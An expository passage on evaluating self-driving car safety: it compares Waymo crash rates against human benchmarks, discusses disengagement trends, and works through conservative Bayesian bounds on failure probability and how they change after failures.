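In July 2026, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers, published its own comparison as a preprint, *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026). The researchers used Waymo's mileage but judged for themselves which crashes to count. They compared about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024 with 222 billion human-driven miles in the same four urban areas.

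Companies and human drivers report different things. Since 2021, a federal order has required operators of automated vehicles to report crashes to the regulator, NHTSA. Until June 2025 this included any physical contact, such as a gate arm touching the roof. Human drivers often don't report even serious damage. Teoh and colleagues therefore read every crash narrative and asked whether a reasonable person would have reported the incident to the police. They counted the 159 of 736 incidents for which they answered "yes" or "maybe". Waymo cars with no driver were involved in 64 of the 159.

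| Outcome | Waymo's rate divided by the human rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| All police-reportable crashes | 0.32 | 0.25 to 0.40 |
| No injury | 0.37 | 0.27 to 0.49 |
| Nonfatal injury | 0.19 | 0.11 to 0.32 |
| Waymo ran into the vehicle ahead | 0.09 | 0.02 to 0.37 |
| Another vehicle ran into the back of the Waymo | 0.60 | 0.35 to 1.03 |
| Crash with a pedestrian | 0.24 | 0.03 to 1.69 |
| Crash with a cyclist | 1.19 | 0.38 to 3.69 |

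Waymo's overall crash rate was 68% below the human rate, and the difference is clear for crashes both with and without injuries. There were only one pedestrian crash and three cyclist crashes, and the intervals for both groups include 1, so we can't tell from this study whether Waymo differs from human drivers for either group. Waymo's larger record does show a difference for both, but that comparison uses the company's own benchmark.

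The reduction in crashes varied by city. It was 35% in San Francisco, 71% in Los Angeles and 76% in Phoenix, while in Austin Waymo's rate was 3% above the human rate. The Austin figure comes from two crashes in about half a million miles, and human drivers would have had 1.9 over the same distance, so it isn't evidence of a problem.

Teoh and colleagues acknowledge that judging narratives is subjective, but only very large errors of judgement would reverse the result. Human drivers would have had about 203 police-reported crashes over the distance Waymo drove. Waymo would reach that number only if 139 more of its incidents counted as reportable, which is nearly half of the 308 that Teoh and colleagues rejected.

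A subtler problem is that the operators write the narratives. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, used a language model to classify the same kind of reports. The coded point of contact showed the automated vehicle striking the other party in 26 crashes, but the model classified only 7 of them that way, even though Jang had instructed it to rely on the contact alone. Jang attributes this to the wording of the reports. Human readers may be more careful, but they face the same risk. When Jang used the coded contact points instead, automated vehicles were still the striking party in rear-end crashes far less often than human drivers. They rear-ended another vehicle about 0.12 times for every time they were rear-ended (95% interval 0.05 to 0.23), compared with 1 for human drivers.

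### Other operators

Nobody can calculate comparable crash rates for the other fleets. Teoh and colleagues counted 50 police-reportable crashes for Cruise (which ended driverless operation in October 2023), 10 for Amazon's Zoox and 10 for the remaining companies, including crashes with a supervising driver. But IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) notes that only Waymo voluntarily provides its driverless mileage, and no federal rule requires the others to. Ten crashes could come from a very safe fleet that drives a lot or a dangerous one that hardly drives. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) notes more generally that incident reports can reveal safety events, but comparisons also need a measure of exposure.

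Jang compared the mix of crash types across all operators with that of human drivers, which does not require mileage. The share of crashes in which one vehicle turns across another's path was 0.23 to 0.46 times the human share, and the share of single-vehicle crashes was 0.19 to 0.56 times the human share. These ratios do not measure how often the vehicles crash. A fleet could have a smaller share of turning crashes because it has more crashes of other kinds.

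Changes in crash counts over time are also hard to interpret. The regulator raised the reporting threshold for property damage in June 2025, so an operator's reported crashes could then fall even if its driving did not improve.

### Choosing the human benchmark

The two comparisons use very different human rates. Teoh and colleagues put the human rate in San Francisco at 1.27 injury crashes per million miles, while Waymo uses 6.71, more than five times as many. (Both count vehicles in crashes.)

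Part of the difference comes from Waymo's correction for crashes not reported to the police. NHTSA estimates that 32% of injury crashes go unreported, so Waymo divides the reported rate by 0.68. Without this correction, the San Francisco benchmark would be about 4.6. Most of the rest probably comes from geography. Teoh and colleagues used the whole urbanized area, including Oakland and other nearby cities. Waymo starts with the county rate and gives more weight to the parts of the city where its cars drive most, which tend to be dense and have more crashes.

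Waymo's approach matches the roads better but involves more modelling. One way to test the result is to compare Waymo's cars with an unfairly low human benchmark. Waymo's injury rate in San Francisco is 0.67 per million miles, including minor injuries that Teoh and colleagues would have left out. That is still 47% lower than their human rate of 1.27, though Waymo's published reduction is 90%. The data therefore support the claim that the cars have fewer injury crashes much more strongly than they support any particular percentage.

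The under-reporting correction has a smaller effect. Removing it for all five cities lowers the human injury rate from 3.77 to about 2.6 per million miles and Waymo's reduction from 82% to 74%. Waymo makes no such correction for airbag deployments or serious injuries, although it considers some under-reporting likely there too, so its comparison probably understates the human rate for those outcomes.

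Differences in time of day are harder to correct for. Human crash rates are higher late at night, but the mileage data are annual averages, so neither study could match the time of day. In the IIHS data, 41% of Waymo's crashes happened in the dark, compared with 27% of human drivers' crashes. Without mileage by time of day, the difference could mean that Waymo's cars drive more at night or that they drive worse at night.

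The results also apply only to the roads the cars used. Both comparisons exclude freeways. *From Stoplights to On-Ramps* (Scanlon, McMurry and colleagues, 2025) provides human crash rates on freeways for future evaluations, but Waymo says it has too few freeway miles to use them yet. Analysts caution that the vehicles travel only on urban roads mapped in advance (Quartz, 2026), and Waymo notes that its present cities have little snow.

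The choice of human driver for comparison also matters. Waymo argues that the average driver is the right comparison for measuring how its service changes safety today. It has also compared its software with a model of an attentive, unimpaired driver, but nobody knows how many miles such people drive, so their crash rate can't be calculated. Teoh and colleagues agree that the average is a legitimate benchmark, but warn that a crash rate below it does not by itself make a system "safe".

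### Empty cars, remote staff and new software

A human-driven car always has someone in it who can be hurt, but a robotaxi often drives empty. In the IIHS sample, 31 of the 64 Waymo cars had no occupants. Of the crashes involving these empty cars, 81% caused only property damage, compared with 55% for occupied cars. Jang found that 28% of driverless vehicles' crashes involved an injury, compared with 66% for human-driven vehicles. For occupied driverless vehicles, the share was 44%. Jang concludes that empty cars account for about 42% of the gap between driverless and human-driven vehicles.

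Waymo replies that it counts injuries to anyone involved, including pedestrians and people in other vehicles, and that airbags deploy whether or not the car is occupied. Crashes in which an airbag deployed fell by 82%, as much as injury crashes did. This is good evidence that empty cars do not explain the whole improvement, but it does not show how much safer a passenger is. Calculating that would require the mileage of occupied cars alone, which Waymo does not publish.

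The crash record covers the cars together with the remote staff who help them. On January 12, 2026, a Waymo car in Austin encountered a stopped school bus. According to the NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, a remote worker in Novi, Michigan, answered "No" to a prompt, and the car drove past the bus while its stop arms were still out. Waymo says that remote staff have always been part of its design and that an independent audit found its programme consistent with industry best practice. A claim about the service can reasonably include remote staff, but it then depends on how many there are and how well they work, so an assessor should list both among the conditions of use.

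The crash rates above omit the school-bus incident because it involved no collision, even though the local school district had reported several such incidents. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026) describes a crash eleven days later in which an empty Waymo hit a nine-year-old in a school zone in Santa Monica. The child had minor injuries, so this crash adds one to the injury count. An assessor can't determine from a crash rate whether the two incidents have a common cause.

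Waymo's record also combines many software versions. The company replies that splitting the miles by version would leave too few for firm conclusions, and that recent versions dominate the total because the fleet has grown so quickly. About a third of the miles were driven in the first half of 2026. The total accurately describes what the service has done so far, but using it to predict how the next version will perform requires an argument that the versions are similar enough to pool.

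### What the record shows about deaths

Waymo does not report deaths separately and says that it has not driven far enough for a statistically significant result. In the IIHS data, 4,895 human drivers were involved in fatal crashes over 222 billion miles, or about 2.2 per 100 million miles. At that rate, the expected number over Waymo's 50 million miles is 1.1. Waymo had none, but a fleet as dangerous as human drivers would have a 33% chance of the same result.

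At the same rate, human drivers would be involved in about six fatal crashes over 271 million miles. The rule of three and its extensions show which conclusions each possible test result would support.

| Fatal crashes in 271 million miles | 95% bound per 100 million miles |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1.1 |
| 1 | 1.7 |
| 2 | 2.3 |
| 3 | 2.9 |

The bound would be below the human rate of 2.2 with zero or one fatal crash, but not with two. This comparison is rough because the IIHS rate is not adjusted to Waymo's streets, but it shows that the conclusion could depend on a single crash, even one that the car did nothing to cause. *Waymo involved in a fatal accident in Dallas (not at fault)* (Alvarez, 2026) reports that in August 2026 a vehicle in Dallas hit a pedestrian and threw them into the path of an empty Waymo. Both comparisons ignore fault, so their counts would include this crash.

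Critics of RAND argue that this wait is unnecessary. They say a car that is much better than people at avoiding minor crashes is probably better at avoiding fatal ones too, so an assessor can use injuries and property damage to learn about deaths. The evidence so far supports them, since serious injuries, the outcome closest to death, have fallen by even more than injuries in general.

Estimating the death rate of self-driving cars from their injury crashes requires their ratio of deaths to injuries, which human data can't provide. Waymo's cars avoid nearly all injury crashes at intersections but only about half of those in which one vehicle runs into another from behind, so their remaining crashes are a different mix from those of human drivers. Self-driving cars may also have rare failures that people don't. In 2023, another vehicle threw a pedestrian into the path of a Cruise car, which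 hit and then dragged the person. A low rate of minor crashes would not have predicted that. The serious-injury results make it unlikely that the death rate is higher than that of human drivers, but they don't measure it.

### Disengagements and their trends

Before a company removes the driver, it has few crashes to count but often many disengagements. Zheng and colleagues base their test plans on disengagement data, which a team can also use to see whether its software is improving.

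A reliability-growth model describes how failures become rarer as developers find and fix faults. In one common form, the expected number of failures after m miles is a × mᵇ, where a and b are estimated from the data, and b is below 1 if the system is improving. Suppose a fleet has 100 disengagements in its first 100,000 miles and 200 in total by 400,000. The total doubled while the distance quadrupled, so b is 0.5. The fleet has averaged one disengagement per 2,000 miles, and the current rate is b times that average, or one per 4,000 miles.

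The model is useful for planning. It predicts that the rate will halve again, to one per 8,000 miles, when the fleet reaches 1.6 million miles. If the team needs one per million miles, the same formula gives 25 billion miles of testing and repair. A manager who sees that figure should look for a better way to improve the software than more driving. Littlewood and Strigini described the same law of diminishing returns, in which the faults that remain after long testing are mostly rare, so removing each one improves reliability less.

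The model cannot establish safety, mainly because a disengagement is not an accident. In the Arizona study by Schwall and colleagues, more than 99.9% of takeovers would not have led to contact even if the software had kept driving. Suppose that one of 1,000 disengagements prevents a crash. If the developers eliminate 500 of the harmless ones, the total halves, but the car is just as dangerous as before. A company can also lower the total without changing the software, by telling its drivers to wait longer before they take over or by choosing easier routes. Conversely, a cautious company that tells its drivers to intervene early can report more disengagements than a careless one.

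Extrapolation also assumes that future changes will work as well as past ones. A new version can introduce a fault that can't be predicted from the earlier trend, and the curve will change only after the fault has caused enough disengagements to notice. Zhao and colleagues (2020) also conclude that extrapolating such trends is unsuitable for safety claims. An assessor can use the curve to decide when the software is ready for a proper test. To support a safety claim, the assessor should freeze the software and count failures that matter, starting again from zero.

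## Adding evidence gathered before the test

If our alarm gets 100,000 checked decisions right, the test alone supports an upper bound of 0.00003 on its failure probability. To claim a smaller one, the assessor can add other evidence, such as how the developers verified the alarm and how well their earlier products worked. Bayesian inference combines this evidence with the test results, but the assessor must first express the other evidence as a prior, a probability distribution over the possible values of the failure probability.

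### Why the choice of prior matters

The choice of prior strongly affects the result when a test produces no failures, but has little effect when it produces many. Suppose three assessors analyse the same test of 100,000 decisions, all correct, and each chooses a prior that looks neutral. The first treats all failure probabilities as equally likely and gets a 95% posterior upper bound of 0.00003. The second uses the Jeffreys prior, a standard choice that gives more weight to values near 0 and 1, and gets 0.000019. The third assumes that the failure probability is equally likely to lie in each tenfold range between one in a billion and 1, and gets 0.0000063. If the test had produced 100 failures, all three would have got a bound of about 0.0012.

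The third assessor's answer also depends on the prior's lower limit, which no affordable test could check. Extending the prior down to one in a trillion lowers the bound to 0.0000036, even though the alarm and the test are the same.

Engineers often choose a standard distribution because it is mathematically convenient. Zhao and colleagues warned in 2020 that a complete distribution usually contains assumptions the assessor can't justify, which could make the reasoning dangerously unsound when failures are few. Strigini, in *Trustworthy quantitative arguments for the safety of AVs*, complains that engineers are usually advised to "pretend they know more than they do".

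Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, measured how much difference such assumptions can make. They wanted 99% posterior probability that a piece of software would handle its next 46 demands correctly. With a uniform prior over the software's failure probability, this took 4,602 demands without a failure. They then kept only the prior's probabilities for three ranges, two covering very low values and one covering everything above them, and assumed the worst about how the probability was spread within each range. The requirement rose to between 39,294 and 46,861 demands, depending on where they drew the boundary between the upper two ranges. Assuming the uniform prior's smooth shape, for which nobody had any evidence, had therefore reduced the requirement by at least 34,000 demands.

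### Two beliefs in place of a complete prior

In conservative Bayesian inference, the assessor states only beliefs that the evidence supports. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (Zhao, Robu and colleagues, 2019) applied this method to self-driving cars using two beliefs, and the 2020 paper extended it.

The first belief is a level of confidence that the system meets its engineering target. For our alarm, the assessor might be 90% confident that it fails at most once in a million decisions. The second is a floor, the lowest value the failure probability could have. For deaths per mile, Zhao and colleagues suggest a floor of 10⁻¹⁵, because a tyre or engine can fail on a highway even if the software is perfect. For a learned component, Salako and Muhammad point to benchmarks on which even the best pedestrian detectors make errors.

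Infinitely many priors fit these two beliefs. One might spread the 90% evenly between the floor and the target, while another might concentrate it near the floor. The method reports the lowest posterior confidence in the claim that any of these priors gives.

### Why the worst prior has only two points

The target is t, the prior confidence in it is θ, and the claimed bound is b, which is above the target. The alarm has made n decisions without a failure. Bayes' theorem multiplies the prior weight of each possible failure probability x by (1 − x)ⁿ, the chance that an alarm with that failure probability would get all n decisions right. This reduces the weight of high values of x more than that of low ones. The theorem then rescales the weights to add up to 1.

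To find the worst prior, we can move the weight around as far as the beliefs allow.

1. A share θ of the weight must stay at or below the target. This weight supports the claim, so the worst place for it is where it loses most in the test, which is at the target itself.
2. The remaining 1 − θ lies above the target. Any of it between the target and the bound would also support the claim, so in the worst case it all lies above the bound.
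3. Weight above the bound counts against the claim and loses least if it is as low as possible, so it goes just above the bound.

All the weight is now at two points, and the posterior confidence in the bound is at least

θ × (1 − t)ⁿ / [θ × (1 − t)ⁿ + (1 − θ) × (1 − b)ⁿ].

Zhao and colleagues prove that no prior consistent with both beliefs gives a lower value. The floor doesn't appear in the formula because the worst prior puts no weight on it. It matters only after a failure. Salako and Muhammad also found that treating false alarms and missed alarms separately doesn't change the result if there are no failures.

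This prior describes an odd situation in which the alarm either just meets its target or is just bad enough to make the claim false. The assessor doesn't have to believe this. Salako and Muhammad explain that someone with the stated beliefs could hold such a prior, and would then be justified in the doubts that follow from it.

### Miles without a death

RAND had asked how far cars must drive without a death to show that they are at least as safe as human drivers. Zhao and colleagues used the formula to revisit this question, assuming that the developers had aimed for one-hundredth of the human death rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles. The table gives the distance needed for 95% confidence. The row for 50% prior confidence was calculated from the same formula.

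| Method | Miles without a death |
|---|---|
| 90% prior confidence in the target | 69 million |
| 50% prior confidence | 273 million |
| 10% prior confidence | 476 million |
| Classical test (RAND) | 275 million |

These figures are easier to understand as odds, with 95% posterior confidence meaning 19 to 1 in favour of the claim. An assessor with 90% prior confidence starts at 9 to 1, so the test has to improve the odds by a factor of only about 2.1. An assessor with 10% prior confidence starts at 1 to 9 and needs a factor of 171. At 50% the factor is 19, which is close to the factor of 20 implied by RAND's test, since a car exactly at the human rate would pass that test one time in 20. The last row still gives classical confidence, which is a different quantity from the posterior confidence in the other three rows.

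Prior confidence matters much more here than how ambitious the target is. With 90% prior confidence in a target only 10 times better than human drivers, the cars need to drive 76 million test miles, compared with 137 million for a target twice as good as human drivers. An assessor can therefore save a lot of driving with a modest target if the evidence for it is strong.

The distances are much shorter for vehicles with less demanding requirements, such as those on farms or industrial sites. If the target is one failure in 10,000 miles and the claim is one in 1,000, an assessor with 90% prior confidence needs about 830 miles without a failure, while the classical test needs about 3,000.

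### What 100,000 decisions support

Our assessor has the opposite problem, with a fixed number of decisions and a bound to find. Solving the formula for b, when both probabilities are small, gives

b ≈ t + ln(19 × (1 − θ)/θ)/n.

With a target of 0.000001, 90% prior confidence and 100,000 decisions without a failure, the logarithm is 0.747 and the bound is 0.000001 + 0.0000075 = 0.0000085. The last column of the table gives the number of failure-free decisions needed to support the claim in our running example that the failure probability is below 1 in 10,000.

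| Prior confidence in the target | Bound after 100,000 decisions | Decisions needed for 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.0000085 | 7,500 |
| 50% | 0.00003 | 29,700 |
| 10% | 0.000052 | 51,900 |

Strong prior confidence that the alarm meets its target improves the classical bound of 0.00003 by a factor of about 3.5. The bound gets worse when prior confidence is weak, because an assessor who thinks the alarm probably misses its target needs more evidence.

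If the assessor's prior confidence that the system meets the target is already 95%, they can claim that it does without any testing. That may be legitimate, but the claim then depends entirely on evidence from before the test.

Testing can bring the bound closer to the target but never below it. Suppose the assessor wants to claim a failure probability below 0.0000005, half the target. The belief that the alarm fails at most once in a million decisions allows for an alarm that fails exactly that often. The worst prior therefore puts no probability below the target, and no test result can raise that probability above zero.

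This limit would become a disadvantage in a very long test. After 2.25 million decisions without a failure, the classical bound and the bound with 90% prior confidence are about equal, at 0.0000013. After 10 million, the classical bound is 0.0000003, while the bound with prior confidence is still just above 0.000001.

To support a bound below the target, the assessor needs evidence for another belief. An assessor who has 90% confidence in the original target and 50% confidence that the failure probability is at most 0.0000001 can support a bound of 0.0000005 after about 6.8 million failure-free decisions. Salako and Muhammad (2025) show that as an assessor adds more such beliefs, the conservative answer approaches that of an ordinary Bayesian analysis with a complete prior.

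### Where the prior confidence comes from

The target is a design decision that developers can derive from the safety requirements for the whole car. Their confidence that they have met it must come from evidence other than the test, or the assessor will count the test results twice.

The best source of such evidence is a safety subsystem simple enough to verify by conventional methods. Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues, in *Conservative claims about the probability of perfection of software-based systems*, study software so simple that it is "possibly perfect", meaning that it may never fail in a particular environment. Zhao and colleagues (2020) would estimate the probability of perfection from the fraction of similar systems, verified in similar ways, that proved free of safety faults after long use. They would then lower the estimate to allow for doubts about the data. Strigini adds that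 a monitor is less likely to be perfect in a complex environment, partly because its designers have to trade missed dangers against false alarms.

Our alarm is a neural network, so this argument doesn't apply to it. If we replaced the network with the RSS formula, engineers could verify the formula's code, but the perception errors of up to 3 m in the earlier example would still cause a failure probability of 0.5%, which is 5,000 times the target.

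Experience with earlier products can also support the prior if the developers built them in the same way for similar use. But high confidence requires many products. If 20 earlier alarms all met the target, the assessor can say with 95% classical confidence only that at least 86% of such alarms meet it. Someone must also have established that each of the 20 did so. For a target of one failure in a million decisions, that would take about 3 million checked decisions per alarm without a failure.

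Zhao and colleagues reject disengagement trends as direct evidence of safety, but they think a reliability-growth model of those trends could also supply a prior belief about the failure rate, which the assessor would then test. Analysts would first have to remove harmless disengagements from the data and add dangerous situations that nobody noticed. They would also need to show that the model's high-confidence predictions had usually been right, which few researchers have checked.

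When the evidence is too varied for a calculation, assessors can turn to expert judgement. Salako and Muhammad (2026) describe formal elicitation methods, in which experts review the evidence and say how surprised they would be by various patterns of success and failure. An analyst then converts their answers into probabilities. The American NUREG-1150 study of nuclear risks used formal elicitation for quantities that lacked enough experimental data. These methods reduce some biases and leave a record that others can examine, but they don't uncover a single correct prior, so two careful groups of experts could still give different figures.

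For the learned part itself, assessors can use evidence of robustness, which means that small changes to an input don't change the network's answer. *A Safety Framework for Critical Systems Utilising Deep Neural Networks* (2020) proposes taking even a single confidence bound from robustness verification as the prior belief. Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, developed a fuller model for classifiers, such as a network that recognises traffic signs. It has four steps:

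1. Divide the possible inputs into cells so small that all the inputs in a cell should have the same right answer.
2. Estimate from recorded data how often an input from each cell occurs in use.
3. Test the network on many slightly different inputs from each cell to find the share it gets wrong.
4. Multiply the two figures for each cell and add up the results.

For example, if a cell makes up 1% of use and the network gets 2% of the cell's inputs wrong, that cell adds 0.0002 to the failure probability.

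Dong and colleagues tried this on three artificial problems in which each input was a pair of numbers. The upper bounds on the failure probability, at 97.5% confidence, were 0.0049, 0.0083 and 0.0053. Real images have far too many cells to check, so the researchers compressed the image data and tested only a random sample of cells.

Bounds of this size are thousands of times higher than our alarm's target. If the assessor's only prior belief were 97.5% confidence in a bound of 0.0049, the theorem could never support a smaller one, even after 100,000 correct decisions. The classical bound after that many correct decisions would be 0.00003, which is far more useful.

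The model also relies on seven assumptions, some of them doubtful. One is that the recorded data reflect actual use, but developers often deliberately balance their training data so that rare classes appear more often. Another is that the network's majority answer is correct in cells with no labelled data, so a region where the network is consistently wrong would look almost free of errors. Dong and colleagues acknowledge this problem and suggest paying people to label such regions. For now, their method is better at comparing networks and finding gaps in the evidence than at justifying 90% confidence in a target of one in a million.

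### Whether the difficulty has only moved

A fair objection is that the method replaces an impossible test with a prior that is equally difficult to justify. Before a car has driven a mile on public roads, its developers would need 90% confidence that it causes less than one death per 9 billion miles. Strigini, who helped develop the method, concedes that the strong prior claims needed for such extreme requirements are "not commonly believable as of now".

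Waymo's record shows how much the result can depend on the prior. In the IIHS data, its cars drove about 50 million miles without a fatal crash, while human drivers were involved in about 2.2 fatal crashes per 100 million miles. An assessor who was 90% confident beforehand that the cars met a target 100 times better than the human rate could now be 96% confident that they are safer than human drivers with respect to fatal crashes. With 50% prior confidence, the figure is 75%, and with 10% it is only 25%.

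Salako and Muhammad recommend sensitivity analysis, which means repeating the calculation with different prior beliefs to see whether the conclusion changes. For our alarm, we can calculate how confident we must be before the test that it meets the target in order to support each claim after 100,000 decisions without a failure.

| Claimed bound | Prior confidence needed |
|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 0.1% |
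| 0.00005 | 12% |
| 0.00003 | 51% |
| 0.00002 | 74% |
| 0.00001 | 89% |
| 0.000005 | 93% |

The claim of 1 in 10,000 holds under almost any prior. Even an assessor who gives the alarm only a 1 in 1,000 chance of meeting its target would accept the claim, so assessors don't need to agree on whether that chance is 50% or 90%. Changing the target to one failure in 100,000 decisions raises the required confidence only to about 0.2%.

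A claim of 1 in 100,000 is much more sensitive to prior confidence. It holds at 90% but fails at 85%, and it's hard to imagine evidence that could reliably distinguish between the two. The objection therefore applies to claims that go well beyond the test, but not to those that the test could nearly support alone. A developer who wants to make the stronger claim should publish the whole table, not just the row that supports it.

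Strigini makes the problem easier in another way, by asking about a limited period of use instead of the long-run failure probability. After our alarm has made 100,000 correct decisions, a uniform prior gives a 50% chance that the next 100,000 will also be correct. With 90% prior confidence in the target, that chance is at least 88%, even under the worst prior for this question. For the next 10,000 decisions, it is nearly 99%. An operator could start with a few cars and extend the service as failure-free driving accumulates. This limits the risk to the public at each stage, but the estimate of that risk still depends on the prior. With 10% prior confidence, the 88% falls to 43%.

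### A worst case for one question only

The worst prior depends on the question, so an assessor must recalculate it for each one. The table shows three questions about our alarm after 100,000 correct decisions, with 90% prior confidence in the target of 0.000001. In each case, the worst prior puts 90% of its weight at the target and 10% at a second point, which differs from question to question.

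| Question | Second point | Worst-case answer |
|---|---|---|
| How confident can we be in a bound of 0.000002? | Just above 0.000002 | 91% |
| What is the expected failure probability? | 0.0000114 | 0.0000014 |
| How likely are 100,000 more correct decisions? | 0.0000082 | 88% |

The expected failure probability is the average of all possible values, weighted by their posterior probabilities. A second point raises this average most at an intermediate value above the target, because one just above the target would barely raise it and a very high one would lose nearly all its weight in the test.

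Suppose the assessor calculates the expected failure probability, then reuses the same prior for the first question because it was conservative in that calculation. This gives 96% confidence in a bound of 0.000002, but the stated beliefs justify only 91%. The system would seem to meet the 95% requirement after 100,000 correct decisions, although reaching 95% would take about 750,000.

An assessor can also make the reverse mistake and use the worst prior for a claimed bound to calculate the expected failure probability. For a bound of 1 in 10,000, that prior has its second point just above the bound, and the test removes almost all the weight from that point. The calculation would give 0.0000010, although the assessor's beliefs allow a value as high as 0.0000014.

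Zhao and colleagues found the same pattern in their fatal-crash calculations. Errors of this kind always make the system look better than the evidence justifies, because the correct worst case is by definition at least as bad as the result from any other permitted prior. Salako and Muhammad (2025) therefore call conservatism "relative, not absolute". An assessor who reports both a bound and a chance of failure-free operation has to find the worst prior for each separately.

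## What one failure does to the claim

If one of our alarm's 100,000 checked decisions is wrong, the classical 95% bound on its failure probability rises from 0.00003 to 0.000047, so the claim of less than one failure in 10,000 decisions still holds. But with 90% prior confidence in the target of 0.000001, the conservative Bayesian bound rises from 0.0000085 to 0.000125, and the claim no longer holds. The size of this increase depends on the floor, the lowest failure probability the assessor considers possible, which had no effect on the bound while there were no failures.

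### Why the floor matters after a failure

Zhao and colleagues (2020) extended the conservative method to tests with failures. If an alarm fails with probability x on each decision, the probability of a given record of k failures in n decisions is xᵏ × (1 − x)ⁿ⁻ᵏ. This probability falls steadily as x increases if k is zero, but if k is 1 or more, it rises from zero to a peak at x = k/n and then falls.

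The 90% of the prior weight at or below the target supports the claim, so the worst case puts all of it at the failure rate in that range where the record is least likely. Without failures, that rate is the target itself. With one failure in 100,000 decisions, the likelihood peaks at a failure rate of 0.00001, ten times the target, so the record is least likely at the floor. Suppose the assessor has set the floor at one failure in a billion decisions. The bound b then follows in three steps.

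1. At the floor, the probability of the record is 10⁻⁹ × (1 − 10⁻⁹)⁹⁹⁹⁹⁹, or about 10⁻⁹. At the target it would be about 900 times higher, so the worst prior puts the 90% at the floor.
2. The other 10% lies just above the bound, where the probability of the record is b × (1 − b)⁹⁹⁹⁹⁹.
3. For 95% posterior confidence, the first weight must end up 19 times as large as the second, so 0.9 × 10⁻⁹ = 19 × 0.1 × b × (1 − b)⁹⁹⁹⁹⁹. The solution above the peak is b = 0.000125.

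An alarm at the floor would have had only a 1 in 10,000 chance of failing during the test, so the failure is strong evidence that this alarm is not at the floor. Worst-case confidence in the claim of 1 in 10,000 drops from more than 99.999% to 66%. To get back to 95%, the assessor would have to check about 22,600 more decisions without finding another failure.

The assumed floor now affects the result, although no practical test could check it. Each thousandfold reduction in the floor adds about 0.00007 to the bound, so a floor of 10⁻¹² gives a bound of 0.0002 and a floor of 10⁻¹⁵ gives 0.00027. With a floor of zero there is no bound, because the 90% could then be assigned to the possibility that the alarm never fails, which a single failure would rule out.

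The gap between the two methods widens with every further failure.

| Failures in 100,000 decisions | Classical bound | Conservative Bayesian bound |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.000030 | 0.0000085 |
| 1 | 0.000047 | 0.000125 |
| 2 | 0.000063 | 0.000257 |
| 4 | 0.000092 | 0.000535 |

The test plan should specify whether the assessor will use the Bayesian or the classical bound. An assessor who chooses after seeing the results, using the Bayesian bound if the test goes well and the classical one if it doesn't, can no longer claim the confidence that either would normally give.

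A better response is to state more prior beliefs, if there is evidence for them. Suppose the assessor had also judged, before the test, that there was at most a 50% chance of a failure probability below one in 10 million. The worst prior could then put only 50% of its probability at the floor. The next 40% would have to be at one in 10 million or higher, and the bound after one failure would be 0.000083 instead of 0.000125. The assessor could therefore still support the claim of 1 in 10,000 by having stated that the alarm is probably not almost perfect.

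### Miles needed when people have died

Zhao and colleagues compared four methods on two records of fatal crashes. They kept the earlier target of one-hundredth of the human death rate and the floor of 10⁻¹⁵ per mile. The table shows how many billions of miles the cars must drive to support each claim with 95% confidence.

| Method | 1 death, claim of 0.412 per 100 million miles | 43 deaths, claim of 0.872 per 100 million miles |
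|---|---|---|
| Classical | 0.243 | 4.97 |
| Uniform prior | 1.15 | 6.40 |
| Jeffreys prior | 0.948 | 6.33 |
| Conservative, 90% prior confidence | 3.88 | 78.9 |

The classical row shows the distance at which a car with the claimed rate would be significantly better than the human rate of 1.09. That is easier to establish than the claims themselves, for which a classical test would need almost exactly the same distances as the uniform prior.

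The conservative method still requires more than three times as much driving after one death and twelve times as much after 43. Zhao and colleagues argue that the larger requirement serves public safety, because the other Bayesian methods rely on a prior whose shape nobody has justified. This argument is strong after one death, when the two standard priors give results that differ by about 20%. After 43 deaths the results differ by only about 1%, so the data largely determine the result whichever of the two priors is used.

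The worst prior also fits the longer record very badly. Over 78.9 billion miles, we would expect no deaths from a car at the floor and nearly 700 from a car at the claimed bound, so neither rate plausibly explains the 43 deaths in the record. An assessor with such a record should revise the prior beliefs rather than ask for another 70 billion miles.

### Restoring a claim after a death

Suppose a company's cars have driven far enough without a death to support a claim, and then one of them kills someone. The company finds no fault in the design, blames bad luck and asks to continue testing. Zhao and colleagues calculated how much farther the cars would have to drive without another death to support the same claim again.

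If prior confidence is 90% and a death occurs just after the 69 million miles needed to show that the system matches human drivers, their formula requires about 1.5 billion more miles, over 20 times the original distance. Similarly, our alarm would need about 1.06 million further correct decisions to restore the bound of 0.0000085, more than ten times the testing budget.

A longer record before the death supports a stronger claim, so at first that claim takes more driving to restore. The additional distance peaks at about 66 billion miles, when the death comes after roughly 20 billion. It then falls to about 9 billion, because cars at the floor are no longer the worst case over a very long record. A car that just met its target would probably have caused several deaths by then, so a single death is even less likely for it than for a car at the floor. The worst prior therefore moves back to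 the target.

The additional distance then stays below about 9.2 billion miles, however long the earlier record. This limit is one divided by the target, which is the average distance between deaths for a car that just meets the target. The corresponding limit for our alarm is a million decisions, and it applies once the record reaches about 6.9 million decisions.

### Testing again after a repair

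All this assumes that the company does not change the software. More often, developers look for the fault and repair it. Zhao and colleagues noted in 2019 that such a redesign could make the earlier data obsolete.

Littlewood and Wright (1997), in *Some conservative stopping rules for the operational testing of safety-critical software*, studied this problem for software that shuts down a nuclear reactor. The goal was 99% confidence that the software would fail on fewer than 1 in 1,000 demands, which takes 4,602 demands without a failure. One proposal was to treat the software as new after a failure and repair, and repeat the same test. This ignores the failure as well as the earlier successes, so it may be less conservative than it seems.

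With a uniform prior, one failure raises the required total from 4,602 demands to 6,635. If the failure comes on demand 1,000, the software has to handle another 5,635 correctly, so repeating the original test would be too lenient. If it comes on the last demand of the original test, 2,033 more are enough. Repeating the original test is sufficient only if the first failure comes on demand 2,033 or later.

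Littlewood and Wright prefer a requirement about future use, such as a 99% probability that the next 46 demands will all succeed. Meeting it also takes 4,602 demands if none fails, but 9,229 if one does. The second test, after the failure, is therefore longer than the first, no matter when the failure occurs.

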